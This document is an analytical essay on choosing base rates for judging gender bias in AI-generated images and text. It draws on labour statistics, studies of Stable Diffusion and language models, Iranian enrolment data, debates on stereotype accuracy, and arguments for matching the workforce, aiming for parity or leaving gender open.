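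A global figure gives the most weight to the countries with the most workers, and it includes the flaws in their statistics, such as the undercounting of women's informal work in India. So it isn't a neutral compromise between countries either.

The year of the base rate matters more in some cases than in others. Women were 35% of the world's graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 2018–23, and Montoya (2024), in *New UIS data show that the share of women in STEM graduates*, reports no progress over ten years, so an evaluator who used a figure from 2014 would get much the same answer. Women were 31% of American chief executives in 2023, while Zheng and colleagues used 33.0%.

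In Iran, women's share of new university students depends heavily on the year chosen. According to the counts in the Statistical Centre of Iran's *Iran Statistical Yearbook 1399*, it was 59% in 2006–07 and 47% in 2020–21. Part of the fall comes from a change in coverage, because the earlier count omits a large and mostly male university of applied science that the later one includes. With that university excluded from both years, the share fell from 59% to 50%.

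### Job categories

Everyday job titles often cover several official occupations with very different gender splits. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, faced this problem when they tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. They wrote five prompts for each occupation, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse", and generated 20 images per prompt with each model. This gave 100 images for each occupation and model, or 8,000 in all. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labelled the gender in each image, and one of the researchers agreed with its label on 48 of 50 images.

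Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. Even in the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown classed as historically female, 57.6% of the images showed men. Women made up 31% of the hair stylists in images from SDXL, the third generation, compared with 92% of hair stylists in the US workforce. The overall share of men was 77% in the first two generations, rose to 81% in SDXL and fell to 70% in the newest, SD 3 Medium.

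Using parity or labour data as the baseline makes almost no difference to the average gap over all 20 jobs, because the BLS shares that Gupta and Brown used happen to average 50% women. The models' averages were 20 to 31 points lower. The baseline matters much more for single jobs, and two of the largest gaps that the paper highlights involve ambiguous job titles.

The BLS has no single occupation called "cleaner". It counts janitors and building cleaners, who are about 29% women, separately from maids and housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89% women. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%, which implies about five janitors for every two maids. The four models drew women in 8% to 20% of their pictures of cleaners.

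| Baseline for "cleaner" | Women in the baseline | Gap for the four Stable Diffusion models | Gap for GPT-image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janitors and building cleaners | 29% | −9 to −21 points | +6 points |
| Weighted average | 46% | −26 to −38 points | −11 points |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 89% | −69 to −81 points | −54 points |

Gupta and Brown point out that the Stable Diffusion models show too few women even against the janitors' figure. That is right, but only just for the model that drew 20% women, because with 100 images its underlying rate could be about 13% to 29%. The last column comes from a small side test in which OpenAI's GPT-image-1 drew seven women in 20 pictures of cleaners. Whether that is too many or too few depends on the category used as the baseline, and the sample is too small to rule out either of the two lower baselines.

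The 46% is also an odd target for a picture, because it combines janitors and maids, while a person in a picture would normally be shown doing one job or the other. A better comparison would sort the images by what they show. If nearly all of them had mops and office corridors, the janitors' share would be the relevant one, and the absence of hotel rooms would be a separate finding about which kind of cleaning the model had learned to associate with the word. The prompt's wording could also affect this, since "in a workplace setting" may suggest an office more strongly than "a headshot" does.

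"Scientist" has the same problem on a larger scale. Gupta and Brown, like Gadhia and colleagues in the OLMo 3 study, matched it to life, physical and social science occupations, which are 48% women. That group includes psychologists (about 75% women), biologists (about 50%) and physicists (about 20%). The models drew women in 1% to 18% of their pictures of scientists, which is 30 to 47 points below the share for the whole group but 2 to 19 points below the share for physicists. A model that drew 18 women in 100 pictures is statistically indistinguishable from the physics workforce. The broad category may fit the word "scientist", but it probably doesn't fit the person in a lab coat whom most people would picture.

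The paper's conclusion that the models depict jobs as more male than the workforce "without exception" is too strong in any case. Women are 9% of American pilots, but the first three generations depicted 12% to 20% of pilots as women. Only SD 3 Medium, at 2%, fell below the workforce share.

### Workers and new entrants

Labour statistics count everyone who holds a job, including people who trained forty years ago, so they change slowly when the gender mix of new entrants shifts. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, 300 of them women. Each year 30 people retire, three of them women, and 30 people join, 18 of them women. Women are 60% of the newcomers, but their share of the profession rises by only 1.5 points a year and reaches 45% after ten years.

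US medicine has followed this pattern. Women have been a majority of medical students since 2019, but they were 46% of doctors in the 2023 BLS data that van der Linden and colleagues used, and 22% of surgeons in the figures that Gupta and Brown used for the same year. Estimates for practising doctors vary by source, and *Beyond the veil*, an article in the Indian newspaper National Herald, gives a range of 38% to 50% for the US. A model that made half of its doctors women would be above most of these figures but below the share among students.

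The share of women is not always higher among new entrants than among those ahead of them. The Iranian yearbook separately counts professional doctorates in the medical field, a category that covers doctors and probably dentists and pharmacists. Women were 60% of graduates in 2019–20, but 50% of all students in 2020–21 and 47% of new students that year. National Herald, citing Iran's medical council, puts women's share of established specialists at 40%.

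In Iran, the gap between women's share of students and their share of workers is much larger outside medicine. Women were half of all university students in 2020–21, but only 13.7% of women aged 15 and over were in the labour force in 2022, compared with 70.7% of men, according to the World Bank's *Iran, Islamic Rep. Gender Landscape*. If there are about as many adult women as men, women make up roughly one sixth of the labour force. So a prompt about an Iranian engineering student needs a different baseline from one about an Iranian engineer, and a model could be close to one baseline but far from the other.

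The wording of a prompt sometimes shows which workforce to use. "A doctor" suggests someone in practice, and "a newly qualified doctor" suggests a recent graduate. The choice is harder for Lum and colleagues' bedtime stories. If a child today is to grow up to be an accountant, the relevant workforce is that of the 2040s, for which there are no counts yet.

### Women in Iranian engineering

The Persian-language study, *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, shows the risk of using a base rate without checking it. Besides the professions described earlier, it tested 66 academic fields in ten disciplines. In a typical prompt, the researchers told the model that a friend was studying computer engineering and asked for the friend's name. They ran each prompt 100 times on four models, in Persian and in English, and inferred gender from the names using name databases.

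In Persian, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no female names among the roughly 900 it generated for nine engineering and technology fields. The paper contrasts this with Iran, where it says women are about 70% of engineering and STEM graduates, citing the UNESCO Institute for Statistics. It suggests that the models may be reproducing Western stereotypes instead of local demographics.

UNESCO's own series does not support that figure. The World Bank's brief on Iran gives 28.6% for 2011 and 31.2% for 2017, and Our World in Data's *Share of women graduating from STEM programs in tertiary education* (2024) confirms that the World Bank takes its numbers on STEM graduates from UNESCO's statistics institute. Iran's official yearbook is consistent with these percentages, and its counts can be used to separate engineering from science.

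| Group in Iran | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|
| STEM graduates, 2017 | 31% | World Bank |
| Engineering graduates, 2019–20 | 22% | Statistical Centre of Iran |
| Basic-science graduates, 2019–20 | 66% | Statistical Centre of Iran |
| Engineering and basic-science graduates together, 2019–20 | 29% | Statistical Centre of Iran |
| New engineering students, 2020–21 | 24% | Statistical Centre of Iran |
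| All engineering students, 2020–21 | 26% | Statistical Centre of Iran |

The yearbook's counts for these years leave out Islamic Azad University, which had raised the student count by about half when it was included the year before. Even if it had half as many engineering students as all the other institutions together, and all of them were women, women would still be only about 51% of engineering students. Impact Iran, a coalition of human rights groups, cites a much larger count of engineering enrolments, with 355,360 women and 1,148,044 men, which is also 24% women.

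The 70% figure may originally have been true of other subjects. *Educational Attainment in Iran* (Elmi, 2009) reported that women were about 70% of students in medical and basic sciences in 2006–07, and that their share was low only in technical and engineering fields. Later versions are broader. Human Rights Watch's *Iran's Islamicisation programme universities threatens civil society* (2012) said women made up over 70% of students on "science and engineering courses" by 2007. Physics Today's *Women taking their place in Iran's tech startups* (2015) repeated a similar claim from *Forbes* about science and technology students. The Persian study's version is about graduates and names engineering first. This origin is a guess, because nobody has documented the chain, but it would explain how a figure for medical and basic sciences became attached to engineering.

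Gemini's lack of female names is a severe skew whether the base rate is 26% or 70%. But after the correction, the paper's other conclusion, that the models ignored an Iranian exception to a Western stereotype, no longer follows, because women's share of engineering students in Iran is close to their share of engineering graduates in France.

The mismatch may be more striking in business and economics, where Gemini also gave no female names in Persian. The yearbook has only six broad fields, so it presumably counts these subjects under humanities, where women are 56% of students. The share of women among business students could differ from that average, but it would have to be far lower to make an all-male list realistic.

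The paper's main score averages |2p − 1| over the categories in a domain, where p is the share of female names, so an even split scores 0 and names of only one gender score 1. This formula measures distance from parity and does not subtract any real-world imbalance, although the paper describes it as measuring "unexplained skew" and isolating latent bias from known real-world imbalances. A model that exactly matched Iran's engineering students, with 26% female names, would score 0.48, nearly half of Gemini's score of 1 for engineering.

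### The pool of candidates

In some tasks the model chooses from a list, and the list supplies the base rate. *Who Gets Cited?* (Jiangen He, 2026) tested such a task with academic references. Four language models each received the title and abstract of a real article and a list of 20, 30 or 48 papers it had cited, and had to pick the ten most relevant. The experiment covered 660 articles from 22 fields. It replaced the real authors' names with invented ones, so that every candidate paper had either all male or all female authors. Across runs, each paper appeared under both male and female names, with the same content and the same place in the list.

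The measure is

selection rate ratio = share of women among the selected papers / share of women among the candidates

and likewise for men. A ratio of 1 means that the model chose women's papers exactly as often as their presence in the list would predict. If five of the 20 candidates have female authors, a model that ignores names will pick 2.5 of them on average, or 25% of its ten references. Against parity, or against a field in which half of the researchers are women, that would look like a large bias, but it comes entirely from the list.

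OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred papers with male names when the list had unequal numbers of men and women, even if men were the minority. Where men were the majority, it chose a given paper about 6% more often under male names than under female ones. In the example with five women among 20 candidates, this would lower women's share of the references from 25% to about 24%. An evaluator who used parity as the base rate would report a gap of 26 points, but only about one of those points would come from the model's preference.

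The two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, mostly favoured whichever gender was more common in the list. Sonnet favoured the majority by about 4%, whether it was male or female. A test that averaged over male-majority and female-majority lists would have found almost no gender preference, because the two preferences cancel. A test that used only balanced lists would also have missed the problem, since none of the four models showed a significant preference when women and men had equal numbers of papers. It isn't clear why GPT-4o's preference for men disappeared in balanced lists, though it may only have become too small to detect.

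The candidate list is the right baseline for judging the selection step, but not necessarily for judging a whole research tool. If the same tool also searches the database and compiles the list, it could leave out women's papers and then choose fairly among the rest, with a selection rate ratio of 1. An evaluator would have to compare the list with all the relevant papers in the database to detect the omission. If scholars in the field have tended to overlook women's work, a list drawn from past citations will underrepresent it too.

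Most stories and pictures have no pool in this sense. Nobody gives the model a list of 16 female and 84 male engineers to depict, so labour statistics can only substitute for a pool.

### Skews that survive every baseline

Evaluators don't need to agree on a base rate if all the plausible ones lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the plausible base rates for a prompt range from L to H, and women's share of the outputs is s. If s is below L, the model shows too few women by at least L − s, whichever base rate is right. If s is above H, it shows too many by at least s − H. The direction of the skew depends on the choice of base rate only when s falls between L and H.

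| Outputs | Women in the outputs | Plausible baselines | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, six language models | 77–100% | 33–50% | +27 to +50 points |
| Iranian engineering students, Gemini 2.0 Flash in Persian | 0% | 16–31% | −16 points |
| Cleaners, four Stable Diffusion models | 8–20% | 29–89% | −9 to −21 points |
| Scientists, four Stable Diffusion models | 1–18% | 20–75% | −2 to −19 points |
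| Cleaners, GPT-image-1 | 35% | 29–89% | Direction unclear |

The base rate for Iranian engineering students can range from 16% women, among those on two-year associate's degrees, to 31%, among doctoral students. For the chief executives in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the base rate could come from the US workforce, the population or parity.

The reply holds up well for the first two rows, because no reasonable choice of population would make either result realistic. It also holds for most of the Stable Diffusion results, except for the models at the upper end of each range, where the smallest gap is within or close to the sampling error. The direction of the gap is unclear only for GPT-image-1's cleaners.

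The test shows only the direction of a gap and its minimum size, and papers usually report a larger figure. By this test, the shortage of female scientists is at least 2 to 19 points, while Gupta and Brown's headline figure is 30 to 47. Comparisons between jobs are also unreliable, because a job with a vague title has a wide range of baselines and will tend to show a smaller minimum gap than a job with a precise one, even if the model treats them alike.

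The result also depends on which groups count as plausible. If groups can be as narrow as the physicists in one laboratory, almost any output would match some real population. The range is only useful if the evaluator fixes it before seeing the results and limits it to groups that an ordinary reader could take the prompt to mean. For the prompt "scientist", that would allow physicists as a group but rule out the staff of a single laboratory.

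A skew that remains whichever labour baseline is used may still come from the training data rather than the model. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, for example, women made up 10% of the engineers in the model's images. That was below every engineering figure at the start of this section, but it matched women's share in the training images whose captions omitted gender.

The labour statistics in these studies provide no base rate for non-binary workers. The BLS table and the Iranian yearbook both divide everyone into women and men, so the non-binary share is missing rather than zero. DeepFace and the name databases in the Persian study use the same two categories. If a language model made three of its 100 nurses non-binary, an evaluator could compare the other 97 with the workforce but could not tell from these statistics whether three was too many or too few.

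## Workforce shares, stereotypes and media portrayals

Even when evaluators agree on which workforce to use as the base rate, its gender split is only one of the patterns a model may have learned. For nursing, a model may also have learned the share of nurses people think are women, the share of women among nurses in films, television and books, or some people's belief that nursing suits women better than men. All four patterns tend to link nursing with women, so a model that makes most nurses women could have learned any of them.

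For other jobs, perceived and workforce shares differ. The British estimates that Garnham and colleagues compared with official data stayed well short of the extremes that real shares reach, so the gap is largest in the most segregated jobs. Media shares can differ from both. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 content analysis in which women were 21.9% of the doctors in US family films. Women were 46% of real US doctors in 2023, and the difference in dates probably accounts for only part of that gap. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues also asked people in four countries who usually does various jobs. In every country, film and television showed substantially fewer women in these jobs than respondents perceived.

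Suitability beliefs concern what women and men are like, not how many of them hold a job. Someone can know that most engineers are men and still think women equally suited to engineering. These beliefs also do not always differ where the workforce does. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) reports that in countries where women headed more government agencies, people saw women as warmer and more caring, but not as more ambitious or competitive. Equal numbers in the media do not guarantee equal treatment either. A series could have as many girls as boys and still give only the boys an interest in science. The British Psychological Society describes a count of children's books that found twice as many male as female protagonists in books for infants, but notes that the researchers did not look at how the characters behaved.

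Researchers sometimes use one of these quantities to measure another. The reasoning for using gender ratios to measure stereotypes, given in *Stimulus Selection Based on Gender Ratios*, is that stereotypes steer people into jobs and penalise those who choose otherwise. The Northwestern article instead traces stereotypes to the jobs that people see women and men doing. Its evidence comes from opinion polls in 22 countries in 1995 and 40 in 2023. In countries where women were more concentrated in fields such as teaching, people believed more strongly that women are caring. That pattern could arise because stereotypes influence which jobs people do, because the jobs people do influence stereotypes, or both. *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* similarly cautions that the high correlation in the British data doesn't establish that people derived their beliefs from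 the real ratios.

### What models answer and what they write

Kazemi, of the World Bank, and colleagues surveyed 695 adults (260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States) about 12 occupations, such as engineer and hairdresser, and 10 household activities, such as shopping for groceries. Respondents said who most often did each one in their country, on a five-point scale from "almost always" men to "almost always" women. Their answers measure perceived shares, not beliefs about who is suited to each role. The researchers then tested models on the same roles in two ways.

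The eight models were five general-purpose ones (GPT-5.1, three of Meta's Llama models and Mistral Small) and three adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. In the direct test, a model generated a sentence or two on who typically does the job in a given country, and GPT-4o-mini placed the answer on the survey's scale. In the media test, the model generated material such as a film or podcast script about, say, an Indian doctor, and GPT-4o-mini identified the main character's gender.

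Direct answers followed local perceptions closely, with an average correlation of 0.81 across the five general-purpose models and the four countries. In the media test, correlations were about 0.23 lower on average across all eight models, and the share of men was higher. Averaged over the 22 roles, the general-purpose models' direct answers implied 44% men, while their generated media had 66%. The researchers treat this comparison as rough because the 44% depends on an assumption that "most often men" means 75% men. They also compare the generated media with film and television, where studies find about 75% men.

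The shift also depended heavily on the language of the prompt.

| Language and country | Men in direct answers | Men in generated media | Significant shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, India | 51% | 84% | Yes |
| Yoruba, Nigeria | 39% | 72% | Yes |
| Swahili, Kenya | 47% | 62% | Yes |
| Hausa, Nigeria | 41% | 50% | No |
| English, US | 41% | 51% | Borderline |
| English, Nigeria | 43% | 51% | No |
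| English, Kenya | 45% | 51% | No |
| English, India | 47% | 51% | No |

In English, women and men were almost equally common, so the male majority comes from Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili. That makes the result easier to reconcile with the surplus of women that Chen, Zhan and colleagues found in English stories. The English figure is 51.3% for all four countries, so the researchers may have pooled those outputs.

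Some of the shift may come from the languages themselves. The sample Hindi prompt in the paper's appendix uses a grammatically masculine word for "person", with masculine verb forms. Yoruba and Swahili have no gendered pronouns, so a reader often has to infer gender from a name or a word such as "mother". The two people who checked GPT-4o-mini's labels read the scripts in English translation, which may add a "he" that the original lacks. Both checkers identified a specific gender in only 71 of 160 scripts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 69 of the 71, but that is weak evidence that its labels for the other 89 are accurate. The 33-point shift is too large to dismiss, though its exact size is uncertain.

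The resemblance to film is also weaker for particular jobs than for the average. The next table shows the eight models' average scores as percentages, counting a character of unclear gender as half a man. The film figures come from an international panel, cited in the paper, whose job categories only roughly match the survey's.

| Role | Men in direct answers | Men in generated media | Men in films |
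|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 21% | 74% | – |
| Primary school teacher | 7% | 38% | – |
| University teacher | 54% | 61% | 94% |
| Doctor | 70% | 58% | 84% |
| Engineer | 82% | 76% | – |
| Legislator | 86% | 67% | 91% |

Doctors and legislators were less often men in the generated media than in the direct answers, and much less often than in films. Across all 22 roles, men's share ranged from 6% to 86% in the direct answers and from 37% to 87% in the generated media, so the main change is that strongly female roles disappeared. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models reflect the media in their training data, but the figures would fit at least as well if the models generally favoured male characters, most strongly in roles that people associate with women. The figure for cooks needs extra caution because "cook" was confused with "police officer" in the Yoruba translation.

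One of the adapted models provides better evidence for the influence of training data. UlizaLlama3, built for Kenya, was the only model to lean towards women in the media test, although the result was borderline. Its developers had trained it on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same underlying architecture, shifted towards men.

The researchers also tried to correct the shift with instructions. Asking for balanced representation moved nearly every model past the survey's level towards women, and GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. A request for balance should weaken the correlation with local perceptions, but a negative correlation means that GPT-5.1 tended to put more women in the roles that people associate with men, which goes beyond balance. Asking models to match the country's actual demographics avoided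 the overshoot but didn't reliably improve the match.

The survey is a limited basis for comparison. Its respondents were recruited through Facebook advertisements, so they were probably younger, more urban and better educated than their compatriots. Their answers are a better guide to the beliefs of likely chatbot users than to those of Nigerians or Indians in general. Some samples were also small. Only 41 people answered in Yoruba and 47 in Hausa, and just 23% of the Hausa group were women.

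### When perceptions and statistics disagree

Kazemi and colleagues compared the survey responses with labour statistics where they could. Across the 12 occupations, the correlation was 0.95 in the United States but only 0.42 in India. The Indian correlation was 0.89 for formal jobs, such as doctor, teacher and engineer, but −0.01 for informal work, such as subsistence farming and handicrafts. Indian respondents were not simply repeating a Western pattern. For example, they thought of secretaries as mostly men, whereas Americans thought of them as women.

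The researchers attribute the mismatch to official labour surveys, which tend to undercount women's informal work. Suppose 50 women and 50 men farm in a village, but the survey records 30 of the women as housewives. The official share of women among farmers is then 20 out of 70, or 29%. A villager who says that women and men farm equally often is right, even though the official figure contradicts this.

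The respondents could equally be wrong. Young city dwellers may have little idea who grows food for their own household in a distant village. They may also have pictured different people from those in the statistics. The survey's example of a handicraft worker was a "potter or carpenter", and those two trades could have quite different gender splits. Because a correlation is symmetric, a low one doesn't show which list is wrong. Records of how women and men in farming households spend their time would be a better check. Even the 0.89 correlation for formal jobs is imprecise, because it covers at most six occupations. With six, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to nearly 1.

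The 2024 test by Bas used only American data, but it compared the five OpenAI models with parity as well as with the ratings and BLS shares. GPT-4o came closest to the ratings and GPT-3.5 Turbo to the BLS shares. All five were much further from parity than from the BLS shares, which Bas counts as bias. But a model that matched the workforce exactly would show the same pattern. For a job that is 95% male, its distance would be 0 from the BLS shares and 0.49 from parity. The prompt also allowed only "male" or "female" as an answer, with no option to decline.

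### The dispute over stereotype accuracy

Psychologists disagree about whether an accurate belief about a group can be a stereotype. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015), in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, define stereotypes as beliefs about groups, which leaves their accuracy open to testing. Researchers can ask people what share of a group has some feature and compare the answers with the real share. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a reply to critics on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jussim cites more than 50 such studies. Nearly all the correlations between beliefs and reality exceeded 0.50 when researchers averaged the beliefs of many people, and about half did for individuals.

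A later review by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall reached similar conclusions about gender. *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people correctly judged which gender was higher on a trait in 85% of 673 comparisons. Beliefs correlated with actual differences at an average of 0.77 when pooled and 0.54 for individuals. People were worse at judging the size of a difference than its direction, and tended to underestimate differences in occupations and overestimate those in personality. A model that copied public beliefs could therefore portray engineers with a more even gender split than the real workforce has, while exaggerating personality differences between women and men.

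The psychologists Bian and Cimpian object that these studies test the wrong kind of belief. They distinguish statistical beliefs, which are about proportions, from generic ones, which are about a category as a whole. People accept that "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% do, but reject "books are paperbacks", although most are. When people hear an unfamiliar generic claim, most assume it holds for more than 90% of the category, and they tend to think it describes something inherent. In one experiment, people's generic beliefs predicted what they expected of a stranger better than their statistical estimates did, with a 53% larger effect.

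This is a good reason to doubt that accurate estimates lead to accurate judgements of people. It is a weaker argument that generic beliefs are false. If no particular percentage makes a generic claim true, no percentage can refute it either. Stegenga (2024), in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, tries to close this gap by treating such claims as statements of probability that can take several forms. An absolute claim requires that most of the group have the feature. A relative claim requires only that the feature be more common in that group than in a comparison group:

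P(feature | group) / P(feature | comparison group) > 1

Suppose 9% of working women and 1% of working men are nurses. "Women are nurses" is then true as a relative claim, since working women are nine times as likely as working men to be nurses, but false as an absolute claim, since most working women are not nurses. A speaker may mean the relative claim and a listener may hear the absolute one. Stegenga also warns against inferring from how often a group does something that its members are naturally disposed to do it, and the nursing figures are no evidence of such a disposition.

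Critics of stereotypes also point out that an average can mislead about individuals. Jussim and colleagues reply that this confuses claims about groups with claims about individuals. One woman engineer doesn't refute the claim that most engineers are men, just as one warm day in Alaska doesn't refute the claim that Alaska is colder than Massachusetts. They also cite evidence that people largely set stereotypes aside when they have useful information about a particular person.

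A model often lacks that information. Suppose it has to translate sentences about 1,000 engineers, 160 of them women, from a language without gendered pronouns. If it always writes "he", it makes 160 errors, all about women. If it picks pronouns at random in proportion to the workforce, it makes about 269 errors, split equally between women and men. So even when the base rate is correct, the policy that makes fewer errors makes them all about the minority.

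### Where a true statistic applies

Even true averages can also mislead people about causes and other settings. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, explains that anyone who believes a statistic also assumes something, usually unstated, about the circumstances in which it would hold. Munton calls these circumstances the statistic's modal profile. They determine where the statistic is projectable, meaning which unobserved cases a person can legitimately apply it to. Someone can hold an accurate belief about the people already counted and still make systematic mistakes by misjudging where else it applies.

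Women were 16% of US engineers in 2023. That figure is a good estimate of the chance that an engineer drawn at random from that workforce is a woman. It is less reliable for a new graduate or an engineer in 2045, and it may be completely wrong for a company that recruits differently. It is least reliable as an estimate of how many women would become engineers if schools and employers treated girls and boys alike. Someone who concludes from the 16% figure that few women are suited to engineering is assuming that it would hold even under equal treatment.

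Even if an evaluator picks the right reference workforce for a prompt, a reader or a model may still treat its gender split as fixed. An evaluator could test a model for this by changing the circumstances in the prompt, such as the country or decade, and checking whether the share of women changes too. A model that made 16% of its engineers women in every country and decade would match the American figure for 2023 but be wrong for almost every other place and time.

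Munton (2023), in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, argues that neglecting a true base rate can sometimes be reasonable. Munton assumes that people learn what is possible from what they experience. If so, keeping beliefs strictly in proportion to the evidence may help people know the world as it is, but make it harder for them to know how it could be different. Munton's 2021 talk, *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge*, connected this to limits on gender stereotypes and to the representation of minorities in children's books. On this view, a child who encounters women engineers only in realistic proportions may conclude that their share could not be higher.

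A single woman engineer shows that a woman can be an engineer, but not that the whole profession could have a different gender balance, and a child is more likely to miss the second possibility. Munton's argument is a reason to depart from the base rate, but it doesn't establish a correct share for a book or a model. That reason is weaker when readers take the outputs as information about the present workforce.

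### Whether a matching share rules out stereotyping

When the share of women in a model's outputs matches labour data, the outputs don't misrepresent how many women do the job in that workforce, provided the statistics are sound, which is doubtful for informal work in India. The outputs could still be stereotyped, because the share doesn't measure how the stories portray the women and men in them.

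Two sets of 100 stories about American engineers could each include 16 women. In one set, the women and men do similar work equally well. In the other, every woman needs a male colleague to explain the mathematics. Both sets match the workforce's gender split equally well, but the second conveys a belief that engineering suits men, which the labour statistics don't support. That problem remains whether or not the gender split in the stories counts as a stereotype. The split could be an accurate stereotype on Jussim's definition, but would not be a stereotype on a definition that requires inaccuracy.

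To detect that problem, evaluators have to examine the content of the stories. For instance, they can specify the character's gender and compare what else changes, as Gadhia and colleagues did. Changing the gender split would not fix the problem. If half of the engineers in the second set were women, 50 stories would contain the stereotype instead of 16.

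## Whether an output should match the real share

Developers also have to decide what share of the engineers a model portrays should be women. In their GPT-2 study, Kirk and colleagues asked whether language models should reflect existing inequalities or correct them. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed studies of image generators and found that researchers disagree on whether the images should show each group equally or match real statistics. In one strand of this work, according to the review, researchers adopted equal shares without justifying that target well.

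Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the gender split in generated pictures fell within a 5% band around the US workforce figure for only 8 of 43 occupations. The other 35 count as failures only if the pictures should have matched those figures. The four main positions are that a model should match the workforce, aim for parity, leave gender open or ask, or choose based on the purpose of the request.

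### Matching the workforce

The argument for matching treats an unspecified engineer as a random one:

1. A request for "an engineer" is not about any particular engineer.
2. The right way to depict no engineer in particular is to draw one at random from the real ones.
3. In the United States, such a draw gives a woman about 16% of the time.
4. So about 16% of the engineers that a model invents for this request should be women.

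The second step is the weak one because the model is not sampling from real engineers. As Zheng and colleagues point out, an invented character has no true gender, so no single output can be an error. A user who asks for one engineer gets either 0% or 100% women, so a single output cannot match the real share of 16%. Even if a model matched that share perfectly, a user who asked for ten engineers would see no women about 17% of the time (0.84 to the tenth power).

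A defender of matching can fairly reply that the standard applies to the model's overall behaviour, not to any one picture. A popular model receives the same request many times, so its answers have a real gender split even if no user ever sees it. This is why van der Linden and colleagues could criticise models that gave every worker in the typical occupation the same gender, although each profile was plausible alone. But if the standard applies to overall behaviour, the 16% no longer follows from what "an engineer" means, and the defender needs some other reason to prefer it to 30% or 50%.

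Zheng and colleagues argue that accurate statistics can't provide that reason. The workforce share results from schooling, training, hiring, promotion and discrimination. They borrow a model with four stages (inborn potential, developed ability, measured ability and a final decision), and differences between groups can enter at each one. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) separates morally decisive factors, which can justify treating people differently, from morally arbitrary ones, which cannot. The 16% reflects both, and the figure alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

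A work can depict a distribution without approving of it. A realistic novel about a 1950s law firm would be worse if half the partners were women. Zheng and colleagues accept this and would allow workforce shares as the target for a workforce simulation or a historical reconstruction, but they object to using those shares when nobody has asked for that kind of realism. The case for matching therefore also depends on the premise that the output is supposed to represent the workforce, which a bare request for a character doesn't establish.

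### Aiming for parity

The usual argument for parity is that the prompt gives no information about gender, so there is no reason to favour women or men, and each should appear half the time. This reasoning relies on what philosophers call the principle of indifference.

A worker's occupation is evidence about their gender. Suppose half of all workers are women, so the odds that a randomly chosen worker is a woman are 1 to 1. If the worker is an American engineer, those odds fall to 16 to 84, or 0.19, because women are about a fifth as likely as men to be engineers. Keeping the estimate at 50% instead of lowering it to 16% would ignore that evidence.

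Someone who favours parity can reply that occupation is evidence of gender only when there is a real person to guess about. If a document mentions a real engineer without giving a name, the occupation helps a reader guess that person's gender, but an invented engineer has no gender to guess. The objection therefore defeats parity as a rule for guessing a real person's gender, but not as a rule for choosing an invented person's. However, the reply also undermines the original argument for parity, because if there is nothing to guess, a lack of information doesn't favour 50% over any other figure.

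Parity needs a different justification, and Zheng and colleagues come close to offering one. They argue that a model distributes the possibility of being portrayed in a role. For ordinary requests, in their view, all residents of the place in the prompt have a claim to that possibility, not only the people who already hold the job. Each resident counts equally unless there is a good reason to rank them, so women should appear in proportion to their share of the population, which is 49.8% in the United States, whether the prompt asks for a CEO or a nurse.

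Matching the real share gives each person equal weight, while parity, which gives each category an equal share, gives more weight to people in smaller categories. If 1% of residents are non-binary and the rest are split evenly between women and men, matching the real share would make 1% of the characters non-binary. Parity across the three categories would make it 33%, giving each non-binary resident about 50 times the weight of each woman or man.

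However, the argument's premise, that treating a group as incompatible with a role requires justification, supports only a minimum share of women. A model that never produced a woman engineer would arguably treat women as incompatible with the role, but one that produced them 16% of the time would not. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a separate assumption, and that without it or a replacement their method yields no target. Anyone who prefers a minimum would have to say how high it should be and who gets the remaining share.

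### Leaving gender open or asking

Both arguments so far assume that the model has to supply a gender, but often it doesn't. It can write "the engineer" throughout, offer two versions or ask what the user wants. The argument for these options is that the user has left the choice of gender open, and the model should avoid making it for them where it easily can.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) favour letting the user choose the gender in a translation. Given the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", for example, a system can show both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

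This approach doesn't work for every request. A photorealistic face will usually look like a woman's or a man's, and a parent at bedtime may not want to answer questions before the story starts. Neutral wording also doesn't add female characters, as the animal stories showed. Supporters can reply that these problems only justify exceptions, and that a model could still leave gender open whenever the format allows it. But the model would then need another rule for the exceptions.

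### Letting the purpose decide

People request characters for different reasons, and a gender split that suits one purpose may be wrong for another. On this view, a developer or user should decide on the purpose first, then choose a split that fits it.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness*, built a tool for image generators that lets the user choose equal shares, real statistics for some place, or a custom target. If the user chooses statistics, a language model looks them up and returns them with sources and a confidence estimate. The tool then divides the request into more specific prompts in the chosen proportions. For 100 pictures of engineers with a target of 16% women, it would send 16 prompts for a woman and 84 for a man. Nizam and Davis tested it mainly on skin tone, where it moved the results towards the chosen target across 36 prompts, and they report that the same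 mechanism extends to gender presentation. They claim only to make the target visible so that people can dispute it, not to know which target is correct.

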